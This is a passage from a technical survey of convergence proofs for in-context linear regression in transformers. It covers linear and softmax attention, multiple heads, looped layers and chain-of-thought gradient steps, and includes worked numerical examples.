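The model computes its prediction by multiplying the query by the key-query matrix, then by a matrix computed from the examples, and finally by the output-value weights. Zhang and colleagues observe that this is a two-layer linear network with the data between the layers. The theory of such networks is well developed and includes the work of Saxe and colleagues on the two-weight system.

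The proof begins by showing that the zero blocks stay at zero. A head could in principle also read the inputs or attend through the labels. But flipping the sign of the hidden rule flips the correct answer and leaves the inputs alone, and because of this symmetry the gradient on those blocks is exactly zero while the blocks are zero. Only $u$ and the $d \times d$ block $W$ ever move, and the population loss becomes

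$$L = \mathrm{tr}(\Lambda) - 2u\,\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda^2 W) + u^2\, \mathrm{tr}(\Gamma \Lambda W \Lambda W^\top).$$

The matrix $\Gamma$ comes from the examples' sample covariance, $\frac1N\sum x_i x_i^\top$. The sample covariance averages to $\Lambda$, but its square averages to $\Gamma\Lambda$, which is larger than $\Lambda^2$ because the sample covariance varies from prompt to prompt. For $d = 1$ and $\Lambda = 1$, the formula reduces to the toy example's two-weight loss, $1 - 2ab + (1 + 2/N)(ab)^2$.

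The loss depends only on the product $uW$ and is convex in that product, with its minimum at $\Gamma^{-1}$. But training updates $u$ and $W$ separately, which creates critical points that are not minima. All of them have $u = 0$, where the head always outputs zero and the loss is $\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)$. The rest of the proof shows that training stays away from them.

With the factor ½ that Zhang and colleagues put in front of the loss, gradient flow obeys

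$$\frac{dW}{dt} = u\Lambda^2 - u^2\,\Gamma\Lambda W\Lambda, \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = \mathrm{tr}(\Lambda^2 W^\top) - u\, \mathrm{tr}(\Gamma\Lambda W\Lambda W^\top).$$

Multiplying the first equation by $W^\top$ and taking the trace gives the same right-hand side as multiplying the second by $u$, so $u^2$ and $\|W\|_F^2$ always change at the same rate. The special initialization makes them equal, so they stay equal throughout training. This property, called balance, is the matrix version of the conservation of $a^2 - b^2$ in the two-weight system.

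Next comes the bound on $\sigma$. At the start,

$$L(0) - \mathrm{tr}(\Lambda) \le \sigma^2\, \|\Lambda\Theta\|_F^2 \left(\sqrt d\, \sigma^2\, \|\Gamma\|_{op} - 2\right),$$

and the condition on $\sigma$ makes the right-hand side negative. The head thus starts out slightly better than one that always answers zero. Gradient flow never increases the loss, so $u$ can never pass through zero, where the loss would be back at $\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)$. Because of balance, $u$ in fact stays above a fixed positive number.

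With $u$ bounded away from zero, the proof establishes a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which states that the gradient cannot be small unless the loss is close to its minimum:

$$\|\nabla L\|^2 \ge \mu\,(L - L_{\min}), \qquad \mu > 0.$$

Along gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. The excess loss $L - L_{\min}$ therefore shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\mu t}$, and $uW$ must converge to $\Gamma^{-1}$. The balance condition $u = \|W\|_F$ gives $u^2 = \|uW\|_F$, which tends to $\|\Gamma^{-1}\|_F$. This determines the separate limits of $u$ and $W$ stated in the theorem.

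The constant $\mu$ is proportional to $\sigma^2$ when $\sigma$ is small, so the guaranteed rate is very slow for small starting weights. The guarantee is a worst-case bound, and finding the actual training time required a different analysis.

### A worked case, and the 2022 construction

For white inputs with $d = 5$ and prompts of $N = 40$ examples, $\Gamma$ is $1 + (d+1)/N = 1.15$ times the identity. The condition on the starting scale is $\sigma < 0.88$, so the initial weights need not be tiny. If $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\Theta\Theta^\top$ is a multiple of the identity, the loss starts at about 4.96, just below the 5 that a head would get by always answering zero, which is enough for the proof. Training ends at $u = 1.39$ and $W = 0.62\, I$, whose product is $0.87\, I$.

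The 2022 construction has the identity in this block. Zhang and colleagues note that, up to rescaling, the only difference is the factor

$$\frac{1}{1 + (d+1)/N} = \frac{40}{46} \approx 0.87.$$

This factor acts as a learning rate, which von Oswald and colleagues left free and tuned by search. Their construction has a loss of 0.75 on these prompts and is not a minimum when the learning rate is 1, but it makes the same predictions as the trained head when the rate is 0.87. So on white inputs, training finds the construction along with its best learning rate. On uneven inputs, it finds a preconditioned step, which the 2022 construction does not include.

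The loss that remains at the minimum is

$$L_{\min} = \frac{d(d+1)}{N + d + 1} = \frac{30}{46} \approx 0.65.$$

That is 13% of the loss from always answering zero. Least squares would make no error on these prompts. Training has fully succeeded in the sense of the theorem, but the network still does not solve the task because its architecture limits it.

Longer prompts at test time reduce the error, but not to zero. With 400 examples, the same trained head's error falls to 0.14. With unlimited examples it falls only to 0.085, because the head still multiplies its answer by 0.87, a factor suited to 40 examples. Zhang and colleagues found that the excess error is the sum of a term proportional to $1/M$, where $M$ is the length of the test prompt, and a term proportional to $1/N^2$, which depends only on the length $N$ of the training prompts.

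### How much the assumptions matter

The starting weights use $\Theta\Theta^\top$ because it has no negative eigenvalues, which ensures that the head's first predictions correlate positively with the right answers. If $W$ were an arbitrary random matrix, $u\,\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda^2 W)$ would be negative half of the time, and the loss would then start above that of always answering zero. The theorem does not cover those starts. The toy example with $a = -b$, where training converges to the saddle point, is the simplest example of how training can fail from such a start.

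The balance condition, that $u$ and $\|W\|_F$ start out equal, matters less. The same argument works without it if the other blocks are zero and the initial loss is below $\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)$. The difference $u^2 - \|W\|_F^2$ stays constant during training, so $W$ stays bounded as long as $u$ does. And $u$ cannot approach zero, because the loss would then have to rise to $\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)$. Training still reaches $uW = \Gamma^{-1}$, but the final values of $u$ and $W$ are different.

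The zero blocks are a more serious restriction. The proof shows that they stay at zero if they start there, but not that small nonzero values shrink to zero. In experiments, von Oswald and colleagues started every weight at a small random value and still found these blocks at zero after training. The result on optimal weights from Mahankali and colleagues places no restriction on the blocks, so if training from any start reaches a global minimum on white inputs with noisy labels, the head must compute a gradient step. But in 2023 nobody had proved that training from a general random start reaches a global minimum.

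Jin, Balasubramanian and Lai (2024), in *In-context Learning for Mixture of Linear Regressions*, relaxed the theorem's assumptions about the data to allow noisy labels, and hidden rules drawn from a finite set of possibilities instead of a normal distribution. Only the average and covariance of the rules matter, and the average must be zero. If it is not, extra terms appear in the equations, and the paper leaves that case open. The starting weights must still be special, and in one respect more so, because they depend on the covariance of the rules the network is supposed to learn. In simulations, four-layer transformers trained from ordinary random weights predicted well. That is encouraging, but these were larger networks, and one cannot tell from good predictions which weights training found.

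Unlimited data is also a strong assumption, and Zhang and colleagues list ordinary stochastic gradient descent as an open question. The earlier experiments suggest that the assumption is reasonable only when training prompts are plentiful, since the head trained on 128 distinct prompts did not align with gradient descent. Even so, the theorem has become a standard tool. In 2026, *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* used the same starting weights and the same limit of infinite training tasks, and built its analysis on the resulting closed formula.

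The remaining simplification is the merged weights, which later papers have begun to remove. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) analyses gradient flow on separately trained keys, queries and values, with the input covariance rotated at random between prompts. The sizes of the factors stay equal during training, much like $u$ and $\|W\|_F$, so a single differential equation describes the whole process. This result required holding two of the other weights at a fixed size, because they otherwise blew up temporarily. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) also trains the three matrices separately, starting the keys and queries at the same multiple of the identity and the values at another. A conservation law holds here too, and the head learns only how strongly to scale each of a fixed set of directions. These starting points are even more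 specialized than the one in the 2023 theorem.

### What happens when the inputs change

Because the theorem gives the final weights exactly, Zhang and colleagues could calculate how the trained head behaves on prompts unlike those in training. Under task shifts, such as noisy labels or a linear rule with far larger coefficients than were typical in training, its predictions still approach the right ones as prompts get longer. If the labels are not a linear function of the inputs, its predictions approach those of the best linear predictor. Changing only the distribution of the query also does little harm when the prompt is long. With a short prompt, the head can predict zero for a query at right angles to all the examples, as the standard transformers in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* also did.

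A covariate shift causes errors because the matrix $\Gamma^{-1}$ is fixed after training and gives correct answers only when it nearly cancels the covariance of the inputs. When the inputs grow, the predictions overshoot, as they did in von Oswald and colleagues' trained layer. In the worked case, doubling the inputs raises the loss to 159, compared with 20 for always predicting zero.

An obvious remedy is to vary the covariance during training. Zhang and colleagues proved a second convergence theorem for prompts that each have their own diagonal covariance matrix, with entries drawn independently at random. Gradient flow again reaches a global minimum from the same kind of start, with a different bound on $\sigma$. But the head still has to use one fixed matrix for every prompt. If the variances come from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the prompts are very long, the best matrix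 is one third of the identity. The head then recovers, on average, only a third of the correct answer. Its estimate is correct for a coordinate with variance 3, but three times too small for one with variance 1. However many examples the prompt holds, the loss never falls below a third of the loss from always answering zero. Training still finds the best matrix, but a single linear head cannot measure a prompt's covariance and invert it.

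Larger networks can do better. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 transformers on 20-dimensional problems with 40, 70 or 100 examples, using either white inputs or random diagonal covariances. The networks trained on white inputs handled random covariances of ordinary size but failed when the researchers multiplied the covariances by 4 or 9. Training on random covariances helped at these larger scales, but the networks still did not match least squares at a factor of 9. The error also jumped whenever a test prompt was longer than the training prompts. The researchers suspect this happens because training never updates the position markers for positions it does not use. The experiments measured only prediction error, and the theorem does not apply to these networks because they use softmax attention and have many layers.

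## 2023 to 2024: the first convergence proofs with softmax attention

The convergence proof for linear attention does not apply to softmax attention, but by early 2024 two groups had proved convergence for softmax layers. In both cases, training reaches weights that have a low loss but do not implement a step of gradient descent.

### Why softmax is harder

The prediction of a linear head is a polynomial in the numbers of the prompt. Exact formulas exist for the average of any polynomial of normally distributed inputs, so Zhang and colleagues could write out the whole population loss. With softmax, each attention weight is instead a ratio. If $p_i$ is the weight on example $i$ and $s_j$ is the score of example $j$, then

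$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial s_j} = p_i\left(\mathbf{1}[i = j] - p_j\right),$$

so every weight depends on every score. When three examples have equal scores, each gets a weight of 1/3. Raising one score by 1 lifts that example's weight to 0.58 and cuts the other two to 0.21, although their own scores have not changed. The average of such ratios over all prompts has no closed form, and neither does the gradient of the population loss.

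One way around this is to simplify the inputs until the attention weights depend on only a few numbers. The other is to let the dimension and the prompt length grow together, approximate the averages, and bound the error.

### Inputs from a fixed set of vectors

*In-Context Convergence of Transformers* (Huang, Cheng and Liang, 2023) simplified the inputs by restricting them to $K$ fixed unit vectors $v_1, \dots, v_K$, all at right angles to each other. Each example input, and the query, is drawn at random from this set, with probability $p_k$ for $v_k$. The labels in each prompt follow a new linear rule without noise. Prompts are long compared with $K$, so each vector normally appears many times.

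The layer has one softmax head with a merged key-query matrix $W$. Its attention weights depend only on the inputs, and it averages only the labels. Huang and colleagues fixed the output-value weight at 1, arguing that in linear attention this weight mainly sets the scale, which softmax already normalises. Training starts from $W = 0$, where the head outputs the average label and the gradient is not zero. In linear attention, by contrast, the point where both weights are zero is a saddle point.

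All examples with the same input get the same weight, so only the total attention $a_m$ on each vector $v_m$ matters. If the query is $v_k$, the squared error averaged over hidden rules is

$$(1 - a_k)^2 + \sum_{m \neq k} a_m^2,$$

which is zero only if all the attention is on examples that match the query. Two kinds of numbers determine the attention: $A_k = v_k^\top W v_k$, the score of a matching example, and $B_{k,n} = v_n^\top W v_k$, the score of an example with a different vector $v_n$. Raising the score of the matching examples always lowers the loss, so $A_k$ never falls during training.

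Suppose first that the vectors are about equally common. Each starts with roughly $1/K$ of the attention. The gradient on $A_k$ is then of order $1/K^2$ and the gradient on each $B_{k,n}$ only of order $1/K^3$, so the matching score grows while the others hardly move. This first phase lasts until $A_k$ reaches about $\log K$. A matching example then weighs $K$ times as much as any other, which makes up for the matching examples being only $1/K$ of the prompt, and together they get about half of the attention. In the second phase the rest of the attention moves to them and the loss converges. With learning rate $\eta$ and a target error of $\epsilon$, the two phases together take at most on the order of

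$$\frac{K^2 \log K}{\eta} + \frac{K \log(K/\sqrt{\epsilon})}{\epsilon\,\eta}$$

steps. The minimum of the loss is not exactly zero, because a prompt can by chance contain no example that matches the query.

Now let one vector, $v_1$, make up a fixed share of all inputs, while each of the others has a probability of about $1/K$. Queries equal to $v_1$ are easy, since a large part of the attention is on the right examples from the start. Training goes straight to convergence for them, in a number of steps that does not depend on $K$. Queries with a rare vector $v_k$ go through four phases:

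1. The score $B_{k,1}$ falls, because examples with the common vector take up much of the attention and cause most of the error. The pull on $B_{k,1}$ is proportional to $a_1^2$ and the pull on $A_k$ to $a_k$, which is about $1/K$. They balance when $a_1$ has dropped to about $1/\sqrt{K}$, at a $B_{k,1}$ of about $-\tfrac12 \log K$.
2. The matching score $A_k$ takes over as the faster-moving number and rises to $\tfrac12 \log K$, while $B_{k,1}$ stays almost where it was.
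3. $A_k$ speeds up, since its gradient grows with the attention that the matching examples already get, and it reaches $\log K$.
4. The remaining attention moves to the matching examples and the error converges.

Huang and colleagues checked this in a small experiment with three vectors in 16 dimensions, prompts of 60 examples, and probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The error for the common vector soon fell to nearly zero. The errors for the two rare vectors fluctuated first and took much longer to reach zero. For queries equal to $v_2$, the attention on $v_1$ fell between epochs 10 and 100, while the attention on the other rare vector rose. A growing $A_2$ would have lowered both, so the drop in $B_{2,1}$ must have been the main cause. By epoch 150 the attention on $v_2$ was rising and the attention on the other two was falling. At epoch 400 the attention map, a table with the query vectors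 as rows and the example vectors as columns, was close to 1 on the diagonal and close to 0 elsewhere.

### A lookup of matching examples

The trained head finds the examples whose input equals the query and returns their average label. A gradient step on these prompts would use the same examples, because $x_i \cdot x_q$ is zero for all the others, but it would divide the sum of their labels by the length of the prompt instead of the number of matches. With three equally common vectors and 60 examples, a gradient step with a learning rate of 3 gives the right answer if exactly 20 examples match the query, but only 75% of it if 15 match. The trained head is right in both cases. It agrees with least squares here whenever a match exists, since the least-squares coefficient along $v_k$ is the average label of the examples at $v_k$.

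The trained head and a gradient step no longer agree on queries outside the fixed set. For the query $2v_1$, the head returns the label of $v_1$, which is half the correct answer. For $v_1 + v_2$, it splits its attention and returns the average of two labels instead of their sum. A gradient step is linear in the query, so it makes neither mistake. The head also cannot predict a value outside the range of the labels in the prompt, because its attention weights are positive and sum to one. Huang and colleagues note that the head works for hidden rules that did not appear in training, but that a change in the inputs would require more training.

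Other proofs show that training can reach the same kind of solution on other data. *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) showed that gradient descent can train a single softmax layer to behave like a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest example. The proof in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) covers prediction from several neighbours in several steps, with attention concentrating on a single example at each step.

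### Several tasks and several heads

Chen and colleagues studied a layer with several softmax heads on regression tasks whose inputs are drawn from a standard normal distribution. They trained the key, query, value and output weights separately. Each prompt holds $N$ examples with noisy labels, and $N$ and the input dimension $d$ are large and of similar size.

Each prompt in this setting contains $I$ regression problems, which the paper calls tasks, and each label is a list of $I$ numbers, one per task. In suitable coordinates, the input splits into $I$ blocks. The $i$-th number in the label depends only on the $d_i$ coordinates in block $i$, through its own rule, which changes from prompt to prompt. The directions that separate the blocks are the same in every prompt, so training can adapt the weights to them.

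In the coordinates that separate the tasks, each head's key and query matrices start out diagonal and equal to each other, with the same small entries in every head. The output and value weights also start out diagonal, but differ between heads. In general coordinates, this is a condition on the weights' singular values and singular vectors, which describe how strongly each matrix stretches space and in which directions. Chen and colleagues proved that gradient flow preserves this structure and changes only the singular values, so a few differential equations describe the whole of training.

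Two numbers per task then describe each head. The first, $\omega_i$, is how strongly the head's attention depends on the inputs of task $i$, and the second, $\mu_i$, is how strongly the head contributes to the answer for task $i$. The researchers' example has 3 heads, 3 tasks, 30 input dimensions, 100 examples and no noise. If the keys and queries also have width 30, the layer has more than 9,000 weights, but 18 numbers are enough to follow its training.

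### Warm-up, emergence and convergence

During the warm-up phase the loss hardly falls, while each task's leading head, the one with the largest $\mu_i$ at the start, extends its lead. All the heads add to the same prediction, so each affects the error that the others see, but this interference is nearly the same for every head while the weights are small. It therefore cancels when one compares two heads. If $\omega_i^\star$ and $\mu_i^\star$ belong to the leading head, $\omega_i$ and $\mu_i$ to another, and $d_e$ is the width of the keys and queries, then for a task of signal strength 1

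$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\mu_i^\star}{\mu_i} \approx d_i\,(\omega_i^\star - \omega_i), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\omega_i^\star}{\omega_i} \approx \frac{\mu_i^\star - \mu_i}{\sqrt{d_e}}.$$

A lead in $\mu$ produces a lead in $\omega$, which in turn increases the lead in $\mu$.

In the emergence phase the loss drops suddenly. The output strength $\mu_i^\star$ changes much faster than $\omega_i^\star$ and soon settles at about $N\omega_i^\star/\phi_i$, where $\phi_i$ is 1 plus the ratio of noise to signal. The growth rate of $\omega_i^\star$ is then proportional to its own square, and the solution is

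$$\omega_i^\star(t) \approx \frac{\omega_0}{1 - t/T_0}, \qquad T_0 = \frac{\phi_i \sqrt{d_e}}{N \omega_0},$$

as long as $\omega_i^\star$ is small. After 90% of the waiting time $T_0$, it has grown only tenfold. If it started at 0.001, it is then at 0.01, about 3% of its final value in the illustration, and it covers most of the remaining distance around $T_0$. The length of the plateau is inversely proportional to $\omega_0$, so a start ten times smaller makes the wait ten times longer. In the two-weight example of linear attention, a smaller start only added a fixed number of steps.

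In the convergence phase the leading head approaches

$$\omega_i^\star \to \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i}}, \qquad \mu_i^\star \to \frac{\sqrt{d_i}}{1 + e\,d_i\phi_i/N},$$

and the other heads stop contributing to task $i$. (For technical reasons, the theorem guarantees this only up to a time that grows exponentially with $\sqrt{d_e}$.) In the illustration, head 1 started with the largest output weight for task 1, head 2 for task 2 and head 3 for task 3, and each head took over that task. The formulas give $\omega = 0.32$ and $\mu = 2.49$ for each head on its own task.

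### What each head computes

A head that attends more sharply relies on fewer examples, and the final value of $\omega_i^\star$ is a compromise. Chen and colleagues showed that the average input under the attention weights is about $Wx_q$. A head that multiplies the weighted labels by $\mu$ therefore predicts correctly on average if $\mu W$ is the identity. A larger $W$ allows a smaller $\mu$, but it also concentrates the attention, and the random error grows in proportion to

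$$\mu^2\, \frac{e^{B}}{N}, \qquad B = \|W\|_F^2.$$

With the best $\mu$ for each $B$, the loss is lowest where $Be^{-B}$ is highest, at $B = 1$, which means $\omega = 1/\sqrt{d_i}$. The random error is then as large as if the head averaged $N/e$ examples with equal weights, or 37 of the 100 in the illustration.

The result is a kernel smoother multiplied by $\mu$. A kernel smoother averages the labels of all examples, giving more weight to those near the query. Chen and colleagues contrast this with Huang and colleagues' solution, which they describe as placing most of the weight on tokens equal to the query. They prove that concentrating on a few examples is wasteful when labels are noisy. This criticism matters less for Huang and colleagues' data, where many examples share the query's input and the head averages over all of them.

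Adding 1 to every label in a prompt distinguishes the kernel smoother from a gradient step. The softmax weights sum to one, so each of the smoother's predictions in the illustration rises by $\mu$, or 2.49. A gradient step multiplies the added 1 by $x_i \cdot x_q$, which averages to zero, so its predictions do not shift on average. Chen and colleagues report the same effect for nonlinear labels, where a head trained on linear tasks magnifies the constant part of the labels by about $\sqrt d$ and shrinks the quadratic part by about the same factor. Separate bias terms would fix the constant part but not the rest. Changing the prompt length does much less harm, because the softmax normalises the weights for any number of examples and the best $\omega$ does not depend on the length.

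### How close the limit is to the best possible

The best single head for several tasks has to divide one attention pattern among them. Chen and colleagues derived its lowest loss and compared it with the loss after training when the number of heads equals the number of tasks. Chen and colleagues state the gap as at least of the order of the number of heads. The full factor applies when prompts are long relative to the dimension, and it is smaller in the illustration. Its numbers give the following losses, as shares of the loss from always answering zero and to leading order:

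| Layer | Remaining loss |
|---|---|
| Best single softmax head | 45% |
| Three softmax heads after training | 21% |
| Lower bound for three softmax heads | 13% |
| Three linear heads, each taking the best gradient step for one task | 10% |

The limit is optimal in the sense that the trained layer's loss is at most about $e \approx 2.7$ times the lowest possible for layers whose heads all attend equally strongly and overlap equally with one another. The lower bound behind this comparison assumes tasks of equal size and strength.

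The last row applies the formula for the best linear head to ten-dimensional tasks. Linear heads taking gradient steps beat the trained softmax layer and even the bound on what softmax layers of this class can do. The theorem thus compares the trained layer only with other softmax layers and does not establish that it is as good as the hand-built algorithm. For long prompts, a trained softmax head has about $e$ times the error of a gradient step because its attention is uneven.

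With more heads than tasks, the extra heads fade, and the trained layer generally falls short of the best possible predictor unless the noise is strong. With fewer heads than tasks, Chen and colleagues have no result on training. They construct a solution for the case where the number of tasks is a multiple of the number of heads, and show that its loss is within a constant factor of their lower bound.

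### What the starting weights decide in advance

The initialization determines which head learns which task. The theorem requires that, for each task, one head starts with the largest output weight by a fixed margin, and that no two tasks share this leading head. Gradient flow widens these margins and never changes which head leads. If leading heads were assigned at random, they would all be different only 22% of the time with three tasks and three heads, and only 0.24% of the time with eight of each. The theorem does not cover initializations that don't meet these conditions.

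The starting weights also contain the directions that separate the tasks, which random weights would not. Chen and colleagues defend this choice by proving that weights of the same form come close to the lowest loss a single head can reach, but the proof does not show that training from general weights would find that form. Because each head's keys and queries start out equal and stay equal, no head can learn to give less weight to examples that resemble the query.

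He, Pan and colleagues (2025) attribute the kernel smoother to this last restriction, a "specialized initialization" that in effect leaves one head per task. Their paper, *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, shares two researchers with the earlier study. When they trained several heads on one task from random weights, the heads together came close to a gradient step.

Head specialisation itself seems to depend less on the exact initialisation. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) analysed stochastic gradient descent on a different problem, in which the answer depends on a single token of the prompt. The heads do not specialise at first, then align one after another with the directions that carry the signal.

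Chen and colleagues also assume that the inputs have equal variance in all directions and no correlations, an assumption that later proofs relax. *In-Context Learning with Representations* (2024) proves convergence in another setting, a layer with several softmax heads trained by ordinary gradient descent. The trained layer uses ridge regression to infer the function behind the prompt. Training therefore reaches an algorithm that Akyürek and colleagues had first built by hand, although the proof covers only what the network computes, not whether its weights match theirs.

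## 2023 to 2026: networks with several layers

A single linear layer takes one gradient step, which leaves 13% of the error in the worked case with 40 examples in 5 dimensions. Networks with more layers can take more steps, but their training is harder to analyse because the second layer's input tokens depend on the first layer's weights, which makes the loss a high-degree polynomial in all the weights.

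### Two layers, and critical points for more

Ahn and colleagues gave every layer the form of the 2022 construction. Layer $\ell$ computes its attention scores from the inputs, using its own key-query matrix $A_\ell$, and reads and writes only the labels, using a fixed output-value weight. The layer therefore takes one gradient step, preconditioned by $A_\ell$.

For two layers and white inputs, they found that if $A_1$ and $A_2$ must be symmetric, some pair of diagonal matrices reaches the lowest loss. The best network in this class takes two gradient steps, with a separate step size for each coordinate in each layer. Networks outside this class, such as those that carry out GD++, can do better.

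Their theorems for deeper networks are weaker. The inputs have covariance $\Lambda$ and the hidden rules have covariance $\Lambda^{-1}$, so every direction contributes equally to the labels. Ahn and colleagues proved that, among the networks in which each $A_\ell$ is a multiple of $\Lambda^{-1}$, there are points where the gradient with respect to all the matrices is arbitrarily close to zero. These networks have one free number per layer. In the proof, they construct a path within this family along which the loss falls as fast as under gradient flow. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the gradient must become tiny somewhere along the path. A second theorem covers networks whose layers also transform the inputs, and for white inputs the resulting algorithm is GD++.

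### Why a critical point is weak evidence

A network that starts exactly at a critical point stays there, but one that starts anywhere else may not end up there. The point may be a saddle, where training from random weights almost never ends, and other critical points may have a lower loss.

Two layers with $d = 1$ and prompts of 10 examples already show the problem. Each layer has a single number, its step size, and the loss is

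$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1 - a_1 s)^2 (1 - a_2 s)^2\right], \qquad s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N x_i^2.$$

If both layers must use the same step size, the best choice is 0.75, with a loss of 0.065. This is a critical point of the two-layer network, because the two layers play the same role and so have equal gradients. It is also a saddle, since raising one step size and lowering the other by the same amount reduces the loss. The minimum loss is 0.048, reached when one layer uses 0.52 and the other 1.15. Both points belong to the family in the theorem, and both carry out two steps of gradient descent, so the theorem does not determine which of them training would find.

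Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that the loss can have several critical points and left classifying them to future work. Their experiments are better evidence about training than the theorem. They used Adam to train three layers of the restricted form from random matrices, on prompts with 20 examples in 5 dimensions. The inputs varied 16 times as much in one direction as in the others. Across five runs, each with a different rotation of the covariance, the loss fell nearly to zero and all three matrices approached multiples of $\Lambda^{-1}$. When the layers could also transform the inputs, the trained weights matched the second theorem. The step sizes increased from the first layer to the last, which makes sense because later layers work on better-conditioned inputs.

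### One layer applied many times

The first convergence proof for more than one layer concerns a looped network, which applies the same layer $L$ times. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, used the same data as Ahn and colleagues. Training adjusts one key-query matrix $A$ and one vector $u$, through which the layer could also mix the inputs into the labels. With $u = 0$ and $\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum x_i x_i^\top$, the population loss is

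$$\mathcal{L}(A) = \mathbb{E}\;\mathrm{tr}\left[\left(I - A^{1/2}\hat\Sigma A^{1/2}\right)^{2L}\right].$$

If every prompt had exactly the covariance $\Lambda$, the choice $A = \Lambda^{-1}$ would make the loss zero. Their first theorem shows that the true minimiser is close to this choice when prompts are long enough. The condition is

$$\frac{8Ld^2}{\sqrt N} \le 2^{-2L}.$$

Every global minimiser then has $u = 0$, so the network carries out exactly $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent. The preconditioning matrix lies between $(1-c)\Lambda^{-1}$ and $(1+c)\Lambda^{-1}$, where $c = 8\,(8Ld^2/\sqrt N)^{1/(2L)}$.

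Because of its constants, the theorem applies only to extremely long prompts. For two loops in five dimensions, the left side is $400/\sqrt N$ and the right side is $1/16$, so $\sqrt N$ must be at least 6,400, or about 41 million examples per prompt. Even at that length, $c$ equals 4, and the theorem only guarantees that $A$ is between $-3$ and 5 times $\Lambda^{-1}$. Bringing $c$ below 1 would take about 2.7 trillion examples per prompt.

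The second theorem concerns training. For white inputs, with $u$ held at zero, gradient flow on $A$ drives the loss down to a small threshold and brings $A$ close to the minimiser. The proof rests on a gradient-dominance condition: whenever the loss is above a threshold proportional to $1/\sqrt N$,

$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(A)\|^2 \ge \frac{1}{16}\, \mathcal{L}(A)^{(2L-1)/L}.$$

This rules out saddle points at any loss above the threshold. Fixing the output-value weight helps, since the one-layer problem had a saddle only because that weight could be zero.

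For $L = 1$ the exponent is 1, and the condition has the same form as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality in the one-layer proof. More loops raise the exponent towards 2. For example, when $d = 1$ and prompts are very long, the loss is $(1-a)^{2L}$ and its squared gradient is $4L^2(1-a)^{4L-2}$, which is $4L^2$ times the loss raised to the power $(2L-1)/L$. The loss becomes flatter near its minimum with every loop, so the guaranteed loss falls like $1/t^2$ for two loops and almost like $1/t$ for many, rather than exponentially. The matrix also converged more slowly in the experiments when the network had more loops.

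Those experiments needed far shorter prompts than the theorems require. In five dimensions, $A$ came very close to the identity even with fewer examples than dimensions. In ten dimensions, one layer looped $L$ times reached roughly the same loss as $L$ separate layers. Networks trained with two or five loops kept improving when run for more loops at test time, including on inputs with a different covariance. By contrast, Von Oswald and colleagues' one-layer head, trained for a single step, had diverged when they applied it repeatedly.

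### Whether the proof shows a gain from looping

*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* points out a gap in this result. The proof guarantees only that the looped network reaches a loss of order $d^{5/2} L\, 4^L / \sqrt N$, whereas a single layer that takes one gradient step reaches a loss of order $d^2/N$, which is smaller for every $N$, $d$ and $L$. On a prompt with 41 million examples in 5 dimensions, one gradient step leaves an error of less than one millionth. The proof therefore shows that training finds a multi-step algorithm, but not that the network predicts better than one layer.

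The weakness comes from how Gatmiry and colleagues estimated the averages in the loss. They expanded high powers of the sample covariance and bounded the resulting sums by a counting argument, and the errors pile up as $L$ grows. The reply uses the fact that for a prompt somewhat longer than $d$, the sample covariance is very likely to be close to the identity. It computes the gradient for such typical prompts and bounds the contribution of the rare others separately. With this estimate, gradient flow on the same looped network, still with white inputs, reaches any loss above roughly

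$$\left(\frac{L^2\, d \log^2 d}{N}\right)^{L}.$$

Prompts now need only be longer than about $d L^2 \log^2 d$, and each extra loop multiplies the achievable loss by another small factor. About $\log d$ loops are enough to make the loss smaller than any fixed power of $1/d$.

In the one-dimensional example, going from 10 to 100 examples per prompt lowers the best one-step loss from 0.167 to 0.020, a factor of about 8, and the best loss with two loops from 0.065 to 0.0011, a factor of nearly 60.

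### Gradient steps written out as chain of thought

The same paper has its own convergence theorem, for a network that writes out its intermediate results. Language models do this in chain of thought, where they generate reasoning steps before the answer and read them back as input. Here the task is to output the hidden rule $w$ itself. The prompt contains the examples and a token holding a starting guess of zero. A single layer of linear attention reads them and generates a new token with a better guess, then repeats this on the longer sequence.

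Without intermediate tokens, a single gradient step again gives the lowest loss. With about as many examples as dimensions, up to logarithmic factors, its error grows almost in proportion to $d$. With about $\log d$ intermediate tokens, some weights let the model take one gradient step per token and recover the rule almost exactly. Gradient flow finds these weights, and the training loss drops to any level $\epsilon$, down to a small power of $1/d$, in a time proportional to $\log d + \log(1/\epsilon)$.

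This result relies on strong supervision. For every training prompt, someone must first run gradient descent with a fixed learning rate $\eta$ and record the successive guesses $w_1, \dots, w_k$. During training, the network receives the recorded guesses as input and learns to predict the next one, and from $w_k$ it must predict the true rule. The network therefore only has to imitate gradient descent one step at a time. The looped network is trained without these intermediate steps, using a loss that depends only on the final prediction.

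The starting weights are also special. Two blocks of weights begin with the same eigenvectors and opposite signs, a third weight stays fixed at $-1$, and everything else is zero. But the theorem covers training both the key-query and the output-value weights, while Gatmiry and colleagues trained only the key-query weights.

At test time the network takes its own guesses as input, so errors could build up even if it imitates each single step well. The paper proves that they do not, and that the network still works for inputs with a different covariance, provided the learning rate is small enough for the largest eigenvalue. In experiments with 20 examples in 10 dimensions, the network was trained with Adam from random weights. The weights converged to the predicted pattern up to a scale factor, whose sign varied with the starting weights. The final error was close to zero and shrank further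 as the number of intermediate steps rose from 10 to 40. One gradient step would have left an error 35% as large as that of always answering zero.

### Depth, width, prompt length and training time

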